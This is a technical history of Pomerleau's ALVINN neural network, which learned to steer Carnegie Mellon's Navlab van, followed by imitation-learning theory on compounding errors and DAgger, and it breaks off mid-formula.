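# ALVINN: the neural network that learned to steer Carnegie Mellon's Navlab

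## The Navlab and the network of 1989

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, was a road-following system that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. It took in a coarse image of the road ahead and output a steering direction. Its core was an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers. A training procedure set those numbers from road images paired with correct steering directions, without a programmed description of a road. Engineers now call this approach end-to-end driving, in which a system trained as a whole turns sensor input into a steering command or a planned path. Pomerleau, then a graduate student, presented the first version at a conference in Denver in November 1988 and published it the following year.

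### The van and its first road followers

The Navlab, or Navigation Laboratory, was a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon converted in 1986. The university's previous outdoor robot, the six-wheeled Terregator, was about the size of a desk and depended on a radio link to a computer elsewhere. Thorpe and Kanade (1987), in *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon*, traced the idea of the van to that experience. With the computers and researchers on board, the video link was no longer a problem, and programmers could immediately see the effect of a change in the code. Thorpe and Kanade (1990), in *First Year End Report for Perception for Outdoor Navigation*, noted that the software improved greatly, "partly out of self-preservation", once its programmers had to ride along. The Navlab carried a colour video camera, a laser range finder (a scanner that measures the distance to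 points in the scene), three Sun workstations and the Warp, a refrigerator-sized parallel supercomputer. A safety driver always sat at the wheel.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided most of the money. It paid for the van under a separate contract and for the vision research through its Strategic Computing Initiative. Within that programme, the company Martin Marietta built and ran its own test vehicle, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, while Carnegie Mellon's job was to work on harder perception problems than the first demonstrations required.

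The group's first road follower searched the image for strong, parallel edges pointing in roughly the right direction, which worked on clearly marked sidewalks. On a tree-lined bicycle path, the strongest parallel edges were often the shadows of the trunks, and as Thorpe and Kanade put it, the program "turned into tree-shadow-following software". By the end of 1986 the Navlab was using colour instead. The new program compared each pixel with several colour classes, some for road and some for everything else. It tallied votes from the pixels to find the road position that best fitted them, then used the result to recalculate the colour classes before taking the next image. It assumed a straight road of fixed width on flat ground, so it had to find only the road's angle and its distance from the vehicle. Thorpe and Kanade reported a failure rate close to zero, but the program had trouble when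 leaves or snow covered the path, when the sun came out suddenly, or when the contrast between sun and shade exceeded the camera's range.

In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich had gone much faster. Their van, VaMoRs, reached 60 miles per hour on the autobahn. It followed lane markings with edge detectors that each searched a small part of the image, and a curve fitted to the detected points fed a sophisticated steering controller. Pomerleau (1992), in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, described nearly all of these systems as sharing one method. The programmer decides which image features matter, writes detectors for them, and writes a rule that turns their positions into a steering direction. The method's weakness was that each new kind of road could require new features. Faded paint or cracked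 pavement could make an edge detector fail even if it worked well on a fresh highway. Carnegie Mellon had separate programs for separate roads, and Thorpe, Hebert and colleagues (1991), in *Toward Autonomous Driving*, discussed three of them: SCARF, which classified colours, YARF, which tracked painted lines, and ALVINN.

### What the network computed

A network with one hidden layer performs the same simple operation twice. Each hidden unit, an artificial neuron between input and output, multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped function that keeps the result within fixed limits. Each output unit then does the same with the values of the hidden units. In symbols, with inputs x, hidden values h and outputs y,

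h_j = f(Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j) and y_k = f(Σ_j v_kj h_j + c_k),

where w and v are the weights, b and c are constants known as biases, and f is the S-shaped function. If the weights from one patch of the image are strongly positive, brightness in that patch raises the hidden unit's value; if they are negative, brightness lowers it. A hidden unit therefore works as a kind of stencil, and comes to respond to some pattern in the input.

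The weights start out random. Back-propagation, the training method, runs an example through the network, measures the error between the actual and desired outputs, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training continues until further epochs bring almost no improvement.

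*ALVINN*, Pomerleau's paper for the Denver conference, describes a network with 1,217 inputs. A 30 by 32 grid of video values supplied 960 of them, using the blue band of the colour image because it gave the highest contrast between the road and its surroundings. Another 256 came from the laser range finder, in an 8 by 32 grid with higher values for nearer objects. The last input was a feedback unit. One of the network's outputs indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the system fed that value back in with the next image. Since the answer rarely changes between successive images, the network could have scored well in training by copying the old value. Pomerleau prevented this by setting the feedback input at random during the early stages of training, until the network had learned to judge the relative brightness from the image itself.

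Each of the 1,217 inputs connected to all 29 hidden units, and each hidden unit connected to all 46 outputs. One output was the brightness unit, and the other 45 were for steering, arranged in a row from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right.

### Steering as a hill

Pomerleau trained the row of 45 output units to produce a "hill" of activation, although a single output, low for left and high for right, would have seemed the more obvious choice. The hill peaked at the unit for the correct turn, defined as the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The target value was 1.00 for that unit, 0.89 for its nearest neighbour on each side, then 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for the next three units out, and zero for all the others. On the road, the van followed the curvature of the most active unit.

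The thesis explains this choice. Suppose that some features of an image support a hard left and others a hard right. With a single output, the two influences cancel and the van goes straight ahead, which neither set of features supports. With a row of units, both candidates can appear and the system can pick the stronger. If only one unit in the row were active, with no hill around it, a shift of a few pixels in the road's position could require that unit to switch off and its neighbour to switch on, so nearly identical images would require abruptly different outputs. With a hill, the same shift changes the output of each unit only slightly.

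Pomerleau later measured the difference, using a smaller network and real images. He trained networks on 100 images of a single-lane road, with four random starts for each type of output, and tested them on 66 images from another stretch of the same road. The average error in curvature, compared with the human driver's steering, was 0.00297 per metre for the hill, 0.00399 for the single active unit and 0.00474 for the single number, 59% more than for the hill. The single-number network did worst because, as its weights showed, all four hidden units had become the same left-or-right detector, two of them with the signs reversed, so the network in effect had only one hidden unit.

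When two directions were equally good, as at a fork in the road, the 1989 network could produce two widely separated peaks in its output, one for each branch, and the steering often swung back and forth between them.

### Simulated roads and a real path

Pomerleau wrote a program that drew artificial roads for training data. Real images would have had to cover many roads in many kinds of light, and he would have had to collect them all again if the camera's angle changed. The generator described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), the technical-report version of the conference paper, had nearly 200 parameters, including road width, curvature, shadows, obstacles and the position of the camera. At a resolution of 30 by 32, its images were hard to tell from real ones. He generated 1,200 of them, with matching range images, and trained the network for 40 epochs. He hoped the network would later learn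 from a person's live driving, but already warned that it would then also need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

On new simulated images, the network then chose a curvature within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. This is a fairly tight standard, since it allows only five of the 45 positions. It does not show what happens when one steering error leads to the next, so Pomerleau also had the network steer along a simulated road that scrolled in response to its commands. The network stayed on the road for trips of several miles. In the main test, it drove the Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking pace.

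A conventional image-processing program from the same university had recently driven the same course about as accurately at one metre per second, twice ALVINN's speed. The speeds are a poor way to compare the methods, because the conventional program ran on the Warp and the network on an ordinary Sun workstation. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau reported that ALVINN later reached 1.8 metres per second using the synthetic-image method, on a 400-metre wooded path on campus, in snow and rain as well as sun.

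Pomerleau put more weight on development time. Back-propagation had produced a fairly successful road follower in half an hour, whereas the vision and navigation groups had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach a similar level. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because the half hour excludes the time spent writing a realistic road generator. That program contained a good deal of human knowledge about what roads look like, but the knowledge went into the training examples rather than the detectors. Pomerleau wanted tests in more kinds of weather and light before drawing firm conclusions about which approach was better.

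### What the hidden units detected

Each video weight corresponds to one place in the image, so the weights of a hidden unit can be drawn as a picture. Pomerleau used these pictures to see what the network had learned, which depended heavily on the roads in the training set. When all the roads had the same width, the hidden units became filters for whole roads. One unit responded to a light road on the left of the image and excited the outputs for a sharp left turn, which would bring the van back to the centre. Another responded to two possible roads, one slightly left and one slightly right, and supported a gentle turn either way. Most units responded to one to three road positions.

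When road widths varied widely, the same training procedure produced edge detectors. A typical unit responded to the left edge of a road darker than its surroundings and supported a broad range of steering directions. This makes sense because the position of one edge does not fix the centre of a road of unknown width, so the network had to combine that unit's output with the output of units that detected the right edge. The new strategy emerged from training without anyone specifying it, whereas a programmer using the older method would have had to notice the difference and write a second detector.

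The range finder contributed much less. Its weights were small but followed a sensible pattern, in which obstacles beside the expected road raised a hidden unit's value and obstacles on the road lowered it. When Pomerleau replaced the range image with a constant one that showed no obstacles, the driving did not get noticeably worse.

Pomerleau acknowledged in his thesis that his reading of the weights by eye did not explain some large ones at the border of one picture. He then used a more exact method, which he called sensitivity analysis. He varied the position and angle of the road in the input and calculated how much each hidden unit contributed to the correct output. In one network with four hidden units, only two helped to activate the correct direction. The other two worked against it for almost every road, but he found that they were still useful because they also suppressed the wrong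 directions.

### The smaller network of 1991

By 1991 Pomerleau had dropped the range finder and the feedback unit. He kept the 960 video inputs and used 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs. Not counting biases, the new network had 4,950 weights (960 × 5 + 5 × 30), less than a seventh of the roughly 36,600 in the 1989 network (1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46). In his thesis he used four hidden units, after trying networks with up to 70 hidden units and up to two hidden layers. None did significantly better than four units in a single layer, and the extra units in larger layers were mostly duplicates. Networks with fewer than four could still follow a broad single-lane road but did worse on highways, where the useful features were thin painted lines.

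The hill acquired a formula. The target value for output unit i was

x_i = exp(−d_i² / 10),

where d_i is the distance, counted in units, between unit i and the correct steering direction. The correct direction no longer had to coincide with a unit. If it fell halfway between two of them, both were at distance 0.5 and had a target of 0.98, and the next units outwards had targets of 0.80, 0.54 and 0.29. Pomerleau chose the constant 10, which sets the width of the hill, by experiment. To read off a command, the system took the centre of mass of the hill around the most active unit, so that the van could also steer in directions between two units.

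He also improved the input image. Shadows look dark in the plain blue band. Dividing blue by the sum of red, green and blue corrects for brightness but makes shadows too bright, because light from the sky is rich in blue. The thesis version added the two values, B/255 + B/(R + G + B), and the shadows nearly vanished. A network that received all three colour bands learned a similar weighting by itself, but training took six times as long.

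Pomerleau later stopped using simulated roads for training. Generating the 1,200 images took about six hours on a Sun-4 workstation, and training took another 45 minutes on the Warp by Pomerleau's later count. A bigger problem was that the network drove well only if the artificial roads closely matched the real one. When the simulated roads curved less than the test road, the network handled sharp bends poorly. A better generator could have fixed that fault, but Pomerleau judged that a generator for multi-lane highways or open country would be prohibitively complex.

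## Learning from a human driver, 1990 to 1992

By 1990 Pomerleau had replaced the simulated roads with a method he called training on-the-fly, in which the network learned from a person driving the Navlab. While the person drove, the van's computers ran back-propagation with the latest camera image as the input and the driver's current steering direction as the target. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives the training time as about five minutes, with the person driving at 4 miles per hour. Researchers now call this general approach, in which supervised learning trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions, behavioural cloning.

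### What a good driver leaves out

A careful driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the camera never records the road from a position that requires a correction. A network driving by itself will eventually drift to one side and receive images unlike any in its training set. Pomerleau had foreseen this problem in 1989, when he suggested that some initial training on simulated roads might supply the missing examples.

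Live images also reach the network in the order the camera records them. If the training run ends on a long straight stretch, the network receives hundreds of nearly identical images that all require the same steering. Each update pushes the weights a little further towards steering straight ahead, and the network loses what it had learned about curves.

Pomerleau rejected the obvious remedy for the missing corrections, which was to have the driver swerve on purpose and let the network learn from the return to the centre. Someone would have had to switch the learning off whenever the driver steered away from the centre and on again for the way back, or the network would also have learned to leave the road. The driver would also have had to swerve on many kinds of road and in many conditions, which would have taken a long time and been dangerous in traffic.

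### Moving the van in software

Pomerleau's solution was to alter the images so that the van appeared to have swerved. The program made 14 copies of each camera image, shifting the van's apparent position by up to 0.6 metres to the left or right and its apparent heading by up to 6 degrees. It chose both amounts at random. Pomerleau's later chapter on the same work, *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, notes that the largest shift moved the road about a third of the way across the bottom of the image.

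The program transformed images as if the ground were flat, though gentle hills and dips did little harm. For each pixel of the new image, it calculated which point on the ground a camera in the displaced position would see there, then copied the value from where that point lay in the original image. On flat ground the correspondence between old and new pixels depends only on the shift and the rotation, so the program could calculate it in advance. Making a displaced image then took no longer than the usual reduction of the camera picture to 30 by 32 pixels.

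Each displaced image also needed a new steering direction, since the driver's own would now be wrong. Pomerleau used a model called pure pursuit, in which a driver steers towards a point in the middle of the road at a fixed distance ahead, the look-ahead distance l. The driver's current arc shows where that target point is, and the displaced van should steer along the arc that leads to the same point. Let d be the sideways distance by which the displaced van would miss the target if it drove straight ahead for the distance l. A circle of radius r that starts along the van's heading passes through the target when (r − d)² + l² = r², which gives

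r = (l² + d²) / (2d).

The distance d depends on the sideways shift s, the rotation θ and the driver's own arc:

d = cos θ · (d_p + s + l tan θ), with d_p = r_p − √(r_p² − l²),

where r_p is the radius of the driver's arc and d_p is how far that arc departs from a straight line over the look-ahead distance.

On a straight road d_p is zero, so if the program shifts the van by 0.5 metres without rotating it, d is 0.5 metres. With a look-ahead of 20 metres, the corrected label is an arc with a radius of about 400 metres, a barely noticeable bend. With a look-ahead of 7 metres, the radius is about 49 metres, so the same error requires a turn eight times as sharp. Rotation has a larger effect. A van that points 6 degrees off the road's direction, with no shift, needs a radius of about 97 metres at a look-ahead of 20 metres.

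The look-ahead distance therefore determines how abruptly the network learns to correct itself. Pomerleau found by experiment that a look-ahead equal to the distance the van covers in two to three seconds gave stable steering from 5 to 55 miles per hour. He also compared the model with measurements of people driving at 50 kilometres per hour, who responded to a one-metre displacement with turns of 511 to 1,194 metres in radius. He reported that the model gives a radius of 594 metres with a look-ahead of 2.3 seconds. With those figures, the formula actually yields about 511 metres, which matches the tightest turns in the human range, so the agreement is looser than he reported.

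Some combinations of shift and rotation required a sharper turn than the network's output row could represent. The sharpest turn in the row usually had a radius of 20 metres. At a look-ahead of 7 metres, for example, the largest shift and the largest rotation in the same direction require a radius of 19 metres. The program discarded such combinations and drew new ones, which kept the network's few hidden units for situations likely to occur.

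### The smear at the edge of the image

If the van appears to stand a metre to the right, the right-hand side of the new image shows ground that the camera never recorded. An early version of the program filled each missing pixel with the value of the nearest recorded point on the ground. Where a painted line met the edge of the original picture, this stretched the line into a horizontal smear. The further the program had shifted the image, the longer the smear, so its length reliably indicated the correct steering direction. The network learned to steer by the smears and drove badly on the road, where there were none.

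Pomerleau fixed this by also using the fact that road edges and painted lines usually run parallel to the direction of travel. The new version filled each missing pixel from the nearest recorded point along a line parallel to the van's original heading, which extended the painted lines naturally. He trained one network with each version on the same two-lane road and tested both on 100 other images from that kind of road. The average distance between the network's steering and the driver's fell from 3.5 to 2.2 units in the 30-unit output row.

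Engineers still face this problem. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) described training at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot. They shifted recorded images using estimates of the distance to each point in the scene, a more detailed model than flat ground. The flaws in the resulting images still varied with the size and direction of the shift, and the network used them to predict the correct action. To counter this, they added random noise to the features the network extracted from the images, which limited the information those features could carry to about 700 bits.

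### The buffer and a test on the road

All 15 views of one moment come from the same stretch of road, so Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 training images. In each cycle, the program took a new camera image, made the 14 altered copies and put all 15 into the buffer in place of 15 old ones. It then ran one pass of back-propagation over the whole buffer. A cycle took about 2.5 seconds on three Sun workstations, and the network needed about 100 cycles, or four minutes of driving, to learn a road.

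Pomerleau tried several ways of choosing which images to discard from the buffer. If the oldest went first, a long right-hand bend could fill the buffer with right turns. Replacing images at random only slowed this down. He next discarded the images on which the network already made the smallest errors, so that the difficult ones stayed. But human drivers sometimes lose concentration, and an image with a wrong steering direction would stay in the buffer until the network had learned to reproduce the mistake. The version he published in 1991 therefore discarded the ten images with the smallest errors and five others at random. It shifted images sideways without rotating them, in steps of 0.25 metres up to 1.75 metres.

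By the time of the thesis, he had found a simpler rule, which was to keep the average steering direction in the buffer as close to straight ahead as possible. If right turns outnumbered left turns, a new left turn replaced one of the right turns. The rule assumes that roads turn left and right equally often in the long run.

To measure how much these methods helped, Pomerleau trained three networks on the same 150 metres of paved bicycle path, which ended in a long right-hand bend. After processing the same number of training images, each network drove the Navlab at 4 miles per hour along a different 100-metre section with a straight and bends in both directions.

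- The network trained on plain camera images, without transformations or a buffer, soon drove off the right side of the path.
- With transformations alone, the network completed the section, but the van was on average 28.9 centimetres to the right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres.
- With transformations and the buffer, the average was 2.7 centimetres to the right and the standard deviation 14.8 centimetres.

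The last step cut the spread of the van's position by a factor of about 4.2, which the thesis calls a 423% improvement in accuracy. The difference mattered because the path averaged 2.9 metres wide, leaving the 2.55-metre-wide van less than 18 centimetres on each side. With transformations alone, the van's average position put its right side past the edge of the pavement.

The test is better evidence for the value of varied training images than for the value of teaching recovery. Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to the right-hand bend at the end of its training, an example of recent images crowding out older ones. He did not test a network with a buffer and no transformations, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

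### Roads, snow and a ditch

Four minutes of driving was enough to train a separate network for each of many kinds of road. Pomerleau trained networks for a suburban street without painted lines, where the van had to keep to the right, and for a track of two wheel ruts with grass between them. Beside a railway line, where the road was hard to make out, he turned the camera towards the rails and the network learned to keep them in the same place in the image. With a camera on the back of the van, ALVINN drove in reverse at up to 10 miles per hour on the narrow bicycle path, while its human trainer, who had to use the mirrors, could manage only 7.

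Each network depended on how the road looked during training. A network trained in sunshine could drive in cloud or rain, but one trained without snow could not drive in snow, nor could one trained in snow drive without it, because a bare road was brighter than its surroundings in the processed image, while a road between snowbanks was darker. Pomerleau did train a single network for both conditions by first collecting images of each and then training on them together.

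Pomerleau reported that on a dirt road with a ditch on its right side, the network drove well in the direction it was trained but swerved from one side to the other in the opposite direction. The hidden units had only weak detectors for the road, which hardly stood out from its surroundings, and relied mainly on the position of the ditch, which was on the left on the return trip. Altering the training images in software to simulate other positions of the van could not have prevented this, because the ditch moved with the road in every altered image and its position still indicated exactly how to steer.

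### Grass and guardrails

The same weakness was more dangerous on a highway. Pomerleau trained a network on less than two miles of a multi-lane highway with grass to the left of the road. The grass appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image and grew as the van moved left. The network gave large weights to that corner and made little use of the rest of the image. A guardrail replaced the dark triangle with a bright one, and on 32 test images with a guardrail, the average steering error was more than twice the average for the full set of 180. Pomerleau judged that the van would have left the road and crashed there.

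A standard remedy was to add Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a small random amount, so that a network cannot rely on accidental details of the training images. Sietsma and Dow had earlier used such noise to cut the error rate of a network that recognised the frequency of a wave from 17% to 0.5%. Pomerleau tried several strengths of noise on the highway images, and every one made the steering worse. The noise hid the painted lines, which were only thin streaks at this resolution, but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network came to depend even more on the grass, the least reliable feature in the picture.

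The disturbances that mattered on the road were whole objects that appeared, disappeared or changed colour. Pomerleau therefore added structured noise, in the form of artificial objects, to the training images. His program altered three out of every four images, in a single place each, and left the fourth unchanged so that the network could still handle clean images.

1. The program picked a starting pixel at random, with a preference for the two upper corners, where objects beside the road tend to appear.
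2. It collected all the connected pixels of similar brightness. If this region was about the size of a real object, from a few tens of pixels to several hundred, the program gave it a new random brightness. A patch of dark grass might turn white, or vanish into its surroundings.
3. If the region was too small or too large to be an object, the program drew a new one there and filled it with a single random brightness.

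The new objects needed plausible shapes, and Pomerleau took them from the network's own weights. The program chose a hidden unit at random and compared the weight w_i from each pixel i with the weight w_s from the starting pixel s. A pixel became part of the object if

α |w_i − w_s| + (1 − α) ‖i − s‖

stayed below a threshold, where ‖i − s‖ is the distance between the two pixels. With α at 0 the object would be a disc, and with α at 1 it would follow the pattern of the weights wherever that led. Pomerleau drew α at random between 0.1 and 0.3. Because the hidden units had already developed detectors for lines that converge towards the horizon, the artificial objects pointed that way too, and some looked much like passing cars. They also fell where they would disturb the chosen hidden unit most.

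After this training, the weights from the upper corners were small, and the network steered mainly by the line on the left edge of its lane. Its error on the guardrail images was about the same as on the whole test set.

The improvement carried over when Pomerleau tested the networks on a four-lane divided highway. The network trained without structured noise drove for about four miles in light traffic, with no guardrails. It swerved slightly towards or away from other cars, depending on their brightness. Then it reached a bridge with concrete barriers and swerved so sharply that the safety driver took over. The network trained with structured noise crossed the same bridge. On its best run, it drove 21.2 miles at an average of 45 miles per hour, and 14 cars passed it. It stopped only when the width of the road changed. Dickmanns's group had set the previous distance record, 12 miles, on a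 newly painted autobahn closed to other traffic.

For the highway, Pomerleau also lengthened the look-ahead to 45 metres and limited the sharpest turn to a radius of 100 metres, so that the van could not veer suddenly into another lane. The network's two other long runs covered slightly over 10 miles each, so comparing 4 miles with 21.2 probably overstates the typical gain. The bridge crossing is better evidence, because the other network had failed there.

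Pomerleau considered whether training on more driving would be a simpler way to get the same result. He doubted it, because bridges are rare. Over many miles, using the grass to steer slightly reduces the network's error on almost every image and causes a large error on very few, so it still lowers the average error. Giving more weight to large errors would help with bridges, but it would also make the network copy the driver's lapses, and it could not teach the network about a bridge missing from the training data. His own method was also limited because it placed most of the artificial objects near the edges of the image, whereas in heavy traffic a car directly ahead can hide the lane markings.

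### Measuring the driving

To measure accuracy, Pomerleau marked the centre of the bicycle path every metre with paint too faint for the network to detect. He ran a narrow tube from a bucket of water to the middle of the van's rear axle, so the van dripped a trail as it drove. After each run, before the water dried, he measured the distance between the trail and the marks.

Over three runs on a 140-metre section at 5 miles per hour, the van under ALVINN's control was on average 1.6 centimetres to the right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 7.2 centimetres. The person who had trained the network averaged 4.0 centimetres to the right, with a spread of 5.47 centimetres, which the thesis calls a "variance" and Pomerleau changed to a standard deviation in the later chapter. The driver was steadier than the network but slightly misjudged where the middle of the van was. The average distance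 from the centre, in either direction, was 6.9 centimetres for the network and 5.7 for the person. The results are close, but the test was short and slow, on a familiar kind of road with fewer fallen leaves on the pavement than in the test of the three networks.

Pomerleau went to this trouble because he distrusted the easier measure, which was to compare the network's steering with the driver's on recorded images. Engineers now call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the system drives and its own actions determine what it sees next. Pomerleau's first objection to the open-loop comparison was that it treats the driver as always right. Second, it covers only the mild situations that arise while a competent person drives, so it cannot measure whether the network recovers from an error. Third, it examines each image in isolation. The network had no memory of earlier images, and only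 real driving could show whether its successive commands kept the van stable. His own figures for the smears and the guardrails came from open-loop tests, so they are weaker evidence than the highway runs and the trail of water.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of current methods, repeats the objection about recovery. Goff and colleagues found that a network's error on recorded driving can be a misleading measure of how well it drives. They trained one network only on recorded human driving and two others in simulators where the network's actions had consequences. The network trained on recordings had the smallest error on held-out recordings, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. But it passed 5 of 24 closed-loop tests of whether the car settled into a good position in its lane, while each of the other two passed all 24.

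Better open-loop scores can narrow the gap. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for recent driving systems. Across seven of them, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not correlate significantly with the quality of closed-loop driving in simulation. A newer score checks each planned path for collisions, departures from the drivable area and lack of progress. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90 across eight systems, though the sample was small and some systems ranked differently on the two measures. This score judges a single four-second plan, so it doesn't measure errors that build up over a longer drive.

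## Why imitators drift: the theory from 2010 onwards

Pomerleau dealt with drift by experiment. About twenty years later, researchers at the same university worked out how much damage it could do in theory. Supervised learning assumes that training examples and test cases come from the same source, each drawn independently of the others. A program that reads handwritten digits roughly satisfies this assumption, because misreading one digit does not change the next. A driving policy, a trained rule that maps each camera image to a steering direction, breaks it because the policy's steering moves the vehicle and so determines the next image. The policy is therefore trained on images that result from the expert's steering but later sees images that result from its own, a mismatch known as distribution shift.

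### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length. In a drive of T steps, each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. If the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε per step in the situations the expert reaches, its expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

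A rough derivation needs only the chance that the policy has already erred. By step t it has had t opportunities, so the probability of at least one mistake is at most tε. Without a mistake, the vehicle is still where the expert would have taken it, and there is no extra cost. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that the training data never covered, and in the worst case every remaining step costs the full 1. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most tε, and the sum over all steps is

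ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is about half of εT² and so within the bound.

At ALVINN's 25 images a second, 1,000 steps take 40 seconds. Suppose ε is 0.0001, or one mistake in 10,000 images. If one mistake did not lead to others, the expected number in a drive would be εT = 0.1. The quadratic bound is 100, a thousand times as many, and the sum above gives about 50. That figure is an average over all drives. About 90% contain no mistakes, and in the rest the policy goes wrong at a random moment and stays wrong, for about 500 steps on average.

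The bound describes the worst case, though some problems come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) cited an example by Kääriäinen in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. The program receives the correct previous item in training but has to rely on its own previous prediction in use. With the same T and ε, the formula for this example gives about 47 mistakes.

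Mistakes usually do less harm in a car, since one slightly wrong steering command moves it very little in a twenty-fifth of a second. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommended treating T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can still do harm, rather than the full number of decisions. If the van always recovered within two seconds, or 50 steps, the expected extra cost in the example would be about 5, even if each of those steps counted as a complete failure.

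### DAgger

One of Ross and Bagnell's early remedies was to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert. It then takes the first step, the expert takes over, and the second policy learns from what the expert does next. Each policy is trained on the situations it will meet in use, so the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T. But a 40-second drive would need 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

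Ross, Gordon and Bagnell replaced them with a single policy and a growing set of data. They called the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and the program records each situation together with the expert's action.
2. Supervised learning trains a policy on these pairs.
3. The policy drives. For each situation it reaches, the expert gives the correct action, which the program records but does not carry out.
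4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the program keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert can also control a share of the steps in early rounds, as long as the average share shrinks towards zero. This stops the poor early policies from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

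After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected cost that exceeds the expert's by no more than

uTε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the situations from all N rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

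The guarantee has other conditions. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the proof for a limited number of drives per round requires about u²T² rounds. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Bagnell noted that formal results existed only for certain learners, such as linear predictors, though DAgger often worked well with others. The proof did not cover neural networks like ALVINN's. Finally, the guarantee is weak when ε_N is large, which happens if no single policy can handle both the expert's situations and the learner's.

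The steering experiment resembled ALVINN on a smaller scale. A person played Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where the kart could fall off at any point. The program shrank each image of the game to 25 by 19 pixels and used a linear formula to turn the pixel colours into a joystick position five times a second. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and after a fall the game put it back in the middle of the track. Ross and colleagues ran DAgger for 20 rounds, adding one lap of about 1,000 examples each time, and counted the falls per lap.

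According to Bagnell's later account, a policy trained only on the person's own laps fell three or four times per lap. Training on more laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. Another of Ross and Bagnell's 2010 methods, which gradually replaced the expert with a random mixture of policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

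DAgger did better with the same number of labelled examples, so the difference came from which situations the examples covered. Bagnell also ruled out overfitting, because the first policy's error on held-out images was close to its training error. This is cleaner evidence for teaching recovery than Pomerleau's test of three networks, but it comes from one track, on which the policy both trained and raced, in a game where falling off does no damage.

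In a second experiment, with the game Super Mario Bros., early policies left Mario stuck against obstacles. This produced many nearly identical examples, a problem Pomerleau would have recognised. When the expert controlled a shrinking share of the steps, the average distance per stage rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suggested that the expert's actions had freed Mario and made the data more varied.

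### Invented mistakes and real ones

ALVINN's training program simulated off-centre situations by altering images, and computed the steering labels from geometry. With DAgger, the policy drives and a person labels the situations it encounters.

Pomerleau's method needed a known camera position, fairly flat ground, a model of steering and a guess at how far the van might stray. With these, the person only had to drive normally for a few minutes, and the van never had to leave its lane. The method failed where the geometry did not describe what would really change, such as how another driver would react to a swerve. It also did not help with the misleading ditch beside the dirt road. Finally, it spread its simulated errors over a preset range, whether or not the network tended to make those errors.

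DAgger needs no such model, and its images are real. But it needs an expert for repeated rounds of labelling, and a vehicle that a poor policy can drive without causing harm. On a highway, a safety driver would have to intervene before the car reached many of the situations for which it most needed labels. The labelling is also unnatural, since the expert has to indicate how to steer a vehicle that does not respond to their steering.

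DAgger finds only the mistakes that occur where the policy drives. ALVINN drove well beside the ditch in the direction it had been trained, so more rounds in that direction would not have revealed a problem. A round in the other direction would have, just as a highway round that included a bridge would have exposed the network's reliance on grass.

Bagnell considered Pomerleau's techniques particularly instructive because they dealt with much the same shift that a learner causes when it influences its own test cases. DAgger is still in use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding errors, in which small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes.

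### When copying is enough

The quadratic bound takes ε as given, so it doesn't show how quickly more demonstrations reduce the imitator's errors. Work on this question began with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) and its sequels, which established that quadratic growth is unavoidable for behavioural cloning when the policy may follow an unrelated rule at every time step. By 2021 this research had reached linear growth for one class of policies that use the same rule throughout.

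Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, extended the good news to general classes of policies. They trained with the logarithmic loss, a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, the policy's expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

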